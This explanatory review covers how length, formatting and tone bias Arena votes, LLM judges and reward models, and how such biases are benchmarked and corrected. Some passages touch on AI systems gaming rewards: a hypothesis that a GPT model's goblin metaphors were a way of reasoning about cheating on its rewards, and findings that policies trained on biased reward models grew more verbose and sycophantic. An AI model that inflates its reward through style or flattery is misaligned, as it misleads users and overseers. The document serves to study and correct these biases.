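Users' votes on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena are easier for outsiders to study. The votes show what many people prefer in ordinary use, though they don't reveal any company's reward model.

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the leaderboard estimated how much length and formatting affect the votes. It gave each model a strength β, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and added a term for style:

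P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here z contains the differences in style between the two answers, and γ contains the weight of each difference. For length, the difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which LMSYS then puts on a common scale with the other features. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. The table shows the estimated weights.

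| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on the common scale would win about 56% of votes, while an answer with one unit more bold text would win about 50.5%. Most of the apparent effect of lists and bold disappears once the formula includes length, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more formatting.

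Movva and colleagues found a much larger effect of Markdown in LMArena votes, at 19 points. One possible reason is that their regression didn't control for which model wrote each answer. If stronger models also use more Markdown, the regression attributes some of the effect of their better content to formatting. Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with objectively right answers, where style probably matters less.

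Small effects on individual votes can change a ranking because many models have similar scores. When the formula included all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A developer who chose between models by their original rank would have chosen partly on style.

LMSYS acknowledges that length may still be confounded with quality, for instance when written-out reasoning makes an answer both longer and more accurate. It hoped to run randomised trials in which an answer's length or formatting would not depend on its quality.

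The same kind of correction works for automatic judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses a regression to predict which answer the judge would prefer if both were equally long. The win rates that Zhang and colleagues reported were adjusted this way. The adjustment raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's ranking did not yet correct for length, so the uncorrected judge probably favoured long answers more strongly than people did.

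Later versions control for more of what people may be responding to. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds controls for the number of emojis and for tone, which a language model rates from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. A reward model that learned only that people like cheerful answers would get those requests wrong. The leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also corrects for loading time, since even a slow connection could affect which answer people prefer.

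A developer could fit the same formula to a reward model's choices on the pairs that people voted on. People's votes are noisier than a reward model's choices, so the two sets of weights wouldn't be directly comparable, but the ratios between weights within each set would be. If bold had a tenth of the weight of length in the votes but the same weight as length in the reward model's choices, the reward model would be overvaluing bold relative to length.

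### Checking from outside

Anyone can sample answers from a deployed chatbot, but detecting rare habits requires large samples. In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, someone outside OpenAI tested five GPT models through the company's API, collecting about ten answers per question. GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and it answered "giraffe" all ten times when asked for a creature beginning with G. The author took the results as evidence against the theory that human feedback had caused the habit of mentioning goblins.

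The test was too small to support that conclusion. If one answer in a thousand contained a goblin, a tester would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The questions were also about literal creatures, whereas the habit was to use creatures as metaphors, often in conversations about something else.

Arena had enough traffic to plot how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin" and similar words. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena as saying that it had no instruction in place to suppress them. The plot is independent evidence that the habit existed, but it can't show the cause. People who saw the same outputs suggested different explanations: that a few human raters had loved goblins, that the model was overusing a trick of good writing, and that goblins were a safe way for it to reason about cheating on its rewards.

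Researchers had the same difficulty explaining why ChatGPT overuses "delve", "meticulous" and other words. These words have since become more common in people's speech, in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). The same review describes a study that found that the model's architecture, algorithms and training data didn't explain the overuse, which left human feedback as a likely source. A follow-up found more direct evidence for this, but it tested a Llama model, whose weights are public, rather than ChatGPT.

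To check ChatGPT, an outsider would need the versions from before and after preference training, and the rewards. OpenAI could make the goblin case much easier to check without releasing either model. It could publish the Nerdy reward's scores for a few hundred pairs of responses edited so that only one mentions a creature, the number of datasets in its audit, and the absolute rate of creature words in each model, including those trained after the fix.

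## What a test result does and does not establish

In the format tests by Zhang and colleagues, the reward model FsfairX scored the version with a list higher in 68.5% of 200 edited pairs. This result establishes a bias towards lists only if the edits changed nothing but the list and the prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. The result must also be too large to be due to chance, given how many models and features the researchers tested, and there must be some standard by which the version with the list was no better.

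### The edit, the prompts and chance

Rewriting a list as plain text can produce awkward sentences. To check for this, people could rate the fluency of the plain versions without seeing the lists.

Zhang and colleagues removed lists that language models had written without being asked for them, so their result doesn't show that adding a list to a letter of condolence would raise its score.

Testing seven models on six formats gives 42 chances of a false alarm. A Bonferroni correction for 42 tests widens the range that chance could explain from 43–57% to about 38.5–61.5%. FsfairX's 68.5% for lists is well outside the wider range, but its 59.5% for affirmative openings is inside it. In all, 36 of the 42 figures remain outside. The correction has to cover every test researchers ran, so someone who tried 50 features and published six would have to correct for all 50.

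### Was the version with the list better?

FsfairX is biased towards lists by the neutral standard of 50% that Zhang and colleagues use. But GPT-4 Turbo chose the list in 75.75% of the same pairs, and by that standard FsfairX doesn't overvalue lists. People may not think it overvalues them either, since the human majority favoured structure in at least about three quarters of the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Correctness can't show which standard is right if both versions in a pair make the same claims.

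It is reasonable to treat a shared human preference as legitimate, because a reward model is meant to predict what people prefer, and one that ignored layout would do so less accurately.

Zhang and colleagues reply that training can push even a shared preference too far, because adding formatting is easier than improving content. They also point out that a small group of labelers stands in for all users, whose tastes may differ.

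The strength of the reply depends on what produces the majority. Suppose 65.5% of people prefer a list for every question, and the rest prefer paragraphs. A policy that always writes lists gives 34.5% of people the layout they like less, while one that writes lists at random half the time gives 50% of people the layout they like less, so always using lists isn't excessive in this case.

Overusing lists is harmful if people want them only for some questions and the reward model doesn't reflect this, or if five bullet points help but forty don't. It is also harmful if the policy increases its reward through layout instead of learning to give better answers. A tester can check for the first problem by scoring different kinds of question separately, and for the second by varying the number of list items to see whether the score ever falls when there are too many.

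When an LLM judge is the standard, its own format preferences can affect the test result. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers in which humans had labelled the better one, removed attractive formatting from that answer and added it to the worse one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reversed 22.1% of the choices it had got right before the edits, and the reward model Skywork-V2-8B reversed 20.4%. On this evidence, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is no less swayed by formatting than a reward model it might be used to check. The other judges ranged from 12.2% for Kimi K2 to 61.9% for Auto-J-13B. All of these judges are fairly old by now, so developers would have to repeat the test on the judge they intend to use.

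*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a test that adds equations, step headings and labels to wrong answers and leaves the correct answers as plain text. Choosing a wrong answer is then a mistake rather than a matter of taste. But format bias may not be the cause, because a model that can't solve the problem will also choose wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues call that a judgement error, and to exclude it they count only pairs that the model judged correctly before the formatting changed.

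A tester can sometimes derive a standard for style from correctness. Fein and colleagues argue that, on questions a reward model can answer, the scores should follow this order:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five reward models tested favoured direct wrong answers over hedged ones. This is an error because a warning is useful when an answer is wrong. A preference about lists can't be judged in the same way, because lists don't indicate whether an answer is likely to be right.

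The FsfairX result supports the claim that the model usually scores these answers higher with their lists than without them. Calling this a bias requires the neutral standard, and anyone who adopts that standard should defend it with evidence of what happens in training.

### Why a high benchmark score doesn't rule out a bias

RewardBench grades reward models by how often they score the better of two answers higher. A preference for bold can affect the grade only on pairs in which one answer has more bold than the other, and such pairs are rare. Zhang and colleagues found that only the preferred answer contained bold in 1.44% of Chat pairs, the highest share in any category. *BiasScope* (2026) puts the number of Chat pairs at 358, so this is about five pairs. No Chat pair had bold only in the rejected answer. A reward model that always chose bold would therefore lose nothing on these pairs,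 and its Chat score might rise by about a percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues describe the format bias in RewardBench as minimal, which fits bold text better than lists. In the Safety category, 8.36% of pairs have a list only in the rejected answer, compared with 3.68% that have one only in the preferred answer. Still, many rejected answers in that category give harmful instructions, and a reward model can score those low for their content even if it is strongly biased toward lists.

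Accuracy is a poor measure of a reward model's format bias. In one set of training runs, the ordinary reward model strongly favoured lists and the two-headed one hardly did, yet their accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points in three of the four categories.

A benchmark can also reward a format preference. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in RewardBench's maths pairs, the preferred answer often puts its result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected answer puts it after an "# Answer" heading. A reward model could choose correctly on those pairs by preferring the boxed answer. The paper also describes RewardBench scores as close to saturation, which leaves little room to tell good reward models apart.

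### Benchmarks that set style against quality

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this directly, using pairs in which the worse answer often has the more impressive style. In one example, the reward model URM gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to the wrong sentence with an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics.

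The benchmark has 1,327 prompts about chat, code, maths and safety. Each comes with a right and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups:

- Easy, where the right answer has the more elaborate style
- Normal, where the styles match
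- Hard, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

State-of-the-art reward models averaged 46.6% on Hard in 2024, worse than guessing. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork data and estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the results on RM-Bench. They then retrained it with weights chosen to raise Hard accuracy at the expense of Easy accuracy. The table gives averages over five training runs.

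| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| New weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |

The reward model in the first row has a respectable score on RewardBench 2 but usually chooses the wrong answer when style favours that answer. In the second row, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy has shrunk from 45 points to 17, and Normal accuracy has barely changed. The new model therefore relies less on style but is no better at recognising the right answer when styles match. The weights were chosen using RM-Bench, so the improvement needs confirmation on other tests. Hard accuracy also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points for the original weights and 2.5 for the new ones. A gap of two or three points between two published reward models may therefore be due to chance.

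Published Hard scores on RM-Bench aren't always comparable, because they can be averaged in different ways. The five reward models that Liu, Miao and colleagues tested averaged 52.5% before correction, with each subject weighted by its number of prompts. RM-Bench's own scoring weights the four subjects equally, which would give 46.0%. The first figure is higher because it gives more weight to safety, where the wrong answer is dangerous and its style hardly affects the models' choice. The five models averaged 84.7% in safety, compared with 40.9% in maths, 32.4% in code and 26.1% in chat.

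The chat figure means that these models chose the more elaborate wrong answer about three times in four. Much of that may have little to do with formatting, because the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones 406 or 489. The comparison between a detailed plain answer and a detailed Markdown answer is a better measure of the effect of lists and bold than the Hard average, because only that comparison keeps the level of detail about the same.

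The best current models do far better. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 92.8% on RM-Bench for Skywork-V2-8B, so the model must score at least 78% on Hard, even if it gets everything else right. Yet the same model favours triple spaces in answers about politics. RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so a good score is not evidence that a model is unbiased towards other features.

JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou and colleagues built from the edits described above, covers 12 biases, nine of which apply to reward models. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the answers to test style, and Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded pairs in which it no longer agreed with the human label. The main measure is

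sensitivity = (pairs right before the edits and wrong after) / (pairs right before)

The table gives results for the 304 pairs on formatting.

| Reward model | Right before the edits (%) | Sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B | 82.2 | 20.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 22.2 |
| AllenAI 8B | 82.2 | 35.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 80.9 | 46.8 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 79.3 | 50.2 |

All five reward models are about equally accurate on the original pairs, but the least robust is more than twice as sensitive to formatting as the most robust. This is good evidence that accuracy and resistance to formatting are separate qualities.

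Absolute sensitivity figures are harder to interpret, because any rewriting will change some close decisions in both directions and sensitivity counts only changes for the worse. Over all nine biases, Skywork-V2-8B went from right to wrong on 288 pairs and from wrong to right on 243. Its overall sensitivity is 11.4%, but its accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.056). GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on 118, so it is clearly biased.

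Arena-StyleConflict uses no rewritten answers, because its pairs come from real votes in which people chose the shorter answer. Before correction, the five reward models that Liu, Miao and colleagues tested on it scored between 20.3% (RM-Mistral-7B) and 50.7% (InternLM2-7B).

Those scores are very low, but the way the benchmark selects pairs would lower even a perfect reward model's score. Suppose that in every pair, 60% of voters would choose the longer answer. The benchmark keeps only the pairs in which the actual voter was among the 40% who would choose the shorter one. A reward model that knew the true percentages would choose the longer answer every time and score zero. The benchmark can show that RM-Mistral-7B leans further towards long, formatted answers than InternLM2-7B does, but not that either model leans too far.

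### Judging the size of a bias

Even if a reward model scores the version with a list higher in every edited pair, the list may rarely determine which of two ordinary answers scores higher, because those answers differ in many other ways. To judge whether a bias matters, a developer should compare its strength with the spread of scores among the policy's answers to the same prompt. Sampling 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts and taking the standard deviation within each prompt would be enough to estimate that spread.

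Suppose two reward models both add 0.4 points for a list, and the rest of the score is normally distributed with standard deviation s. If one of two answers has a list,

P(the answer with the list wins) = Φ(0.4 / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the √2 is there because both scores vary. The table gives the result for a small and a large spread, along with best-of-16 when eight of the answers have lists.

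| Spread s | List wins in edited pairs | List wins between two ordinary answers | Best-of-16 picks a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 92% | 99% |
| 2 | 100% | 56% | 59% |

With no bonus, the last two columns would both be 50%. The two reward models have the same bias strength and skew, but the bias dominates selection in one and barely affects it in the other.

Reward models differ in scale. On the unedited JudgeBiasBench pairs, Zhou and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B scored the better answer 9.15 points above the worse one on average, compared with 4.36 for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B. The 0.41 points that Skywork-V2-8B gave for triple spaces on one batch of political prompts look minor next to its 9.15-point gap, but the 2.52 points it gave for invented details are more than a quarter of that gap. This comparison is only a rough guide, because one policy's answers to a prompt may be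 much more alike than two answers of which people judged one better. If so, even a small bonus could often decide which answer is selected.

The spread of scores within a prompt matters most for best-of-N. It also matters for GRPO, which in its usual form divides the scores by their standard deviation within each prompt. For the best policy under a KL penalty, the bonus has to be compared with β, the penalty's coefficient, instead.

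A reward model's format preferences can be large enough to affect how it ranks language models. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models with an ordinary reward model and again with one they had corrected for bold and lists. Llama-3-70B fell three places, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two. The two reward models may also differ in other ways, so format preferences may not explain every change in rank.

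### Do measured biases predict what a policy learns?

Liu, Yao and colleagues report that scores on RM-Bench correlate strongly with the performance of policies trained with PPO. This correlation supports using the benchmark to choose a reward model, but it concerns overall performance. It doesn't show that a reward model with a measured preference for lists will produce a policy that overuses them. Fein and colleagues didn't test what policies learn from their five reward models, and they caution that the starting policy, the training algorithm and the sampling may also affect whether a bias spreads to the policy.

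Edited pairs have a mixed record as predictors. They correctly predicted the effect of the preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted, but not the spread of lists under the reward model without planted pairs, or the spread of the keyword that Hahm and colleagues studied. The score gap between the policy's own answers with and without the keyword predicted its spread better.

The GRPO experiment by Liu, Miao and colleagues is a better test of biases that nobody planted, because they trained the same policies with RM-Mistral-7B before and after correcting it. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy (lower is better).

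| Policy | Rating | Before training | Original reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| | Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Verbosity | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| | Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Both policies became more verbose and more sycophantic with the original scores than with the corrected ones, so the reward model's biases affected the policies. However, the correction could change several features at once, and the experiment used only one reward model. The experiment can't show whether a reward model with twice the bias strength would shift the policy twice as far.

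Testing how well a measured bias predicts what a policy learns would take ten or more reward models that differ in how strongly they favour lists. A researcher could measure each model's preference on edited pairs and on the policy's own answers, divide both measurements by the spread of scores within a prompt, and then train the same policy on each reward model with the same settings. Counting the lists each trained policy writes would show which measurement better predicts the outcome and how large a bias has to be before users notice it.
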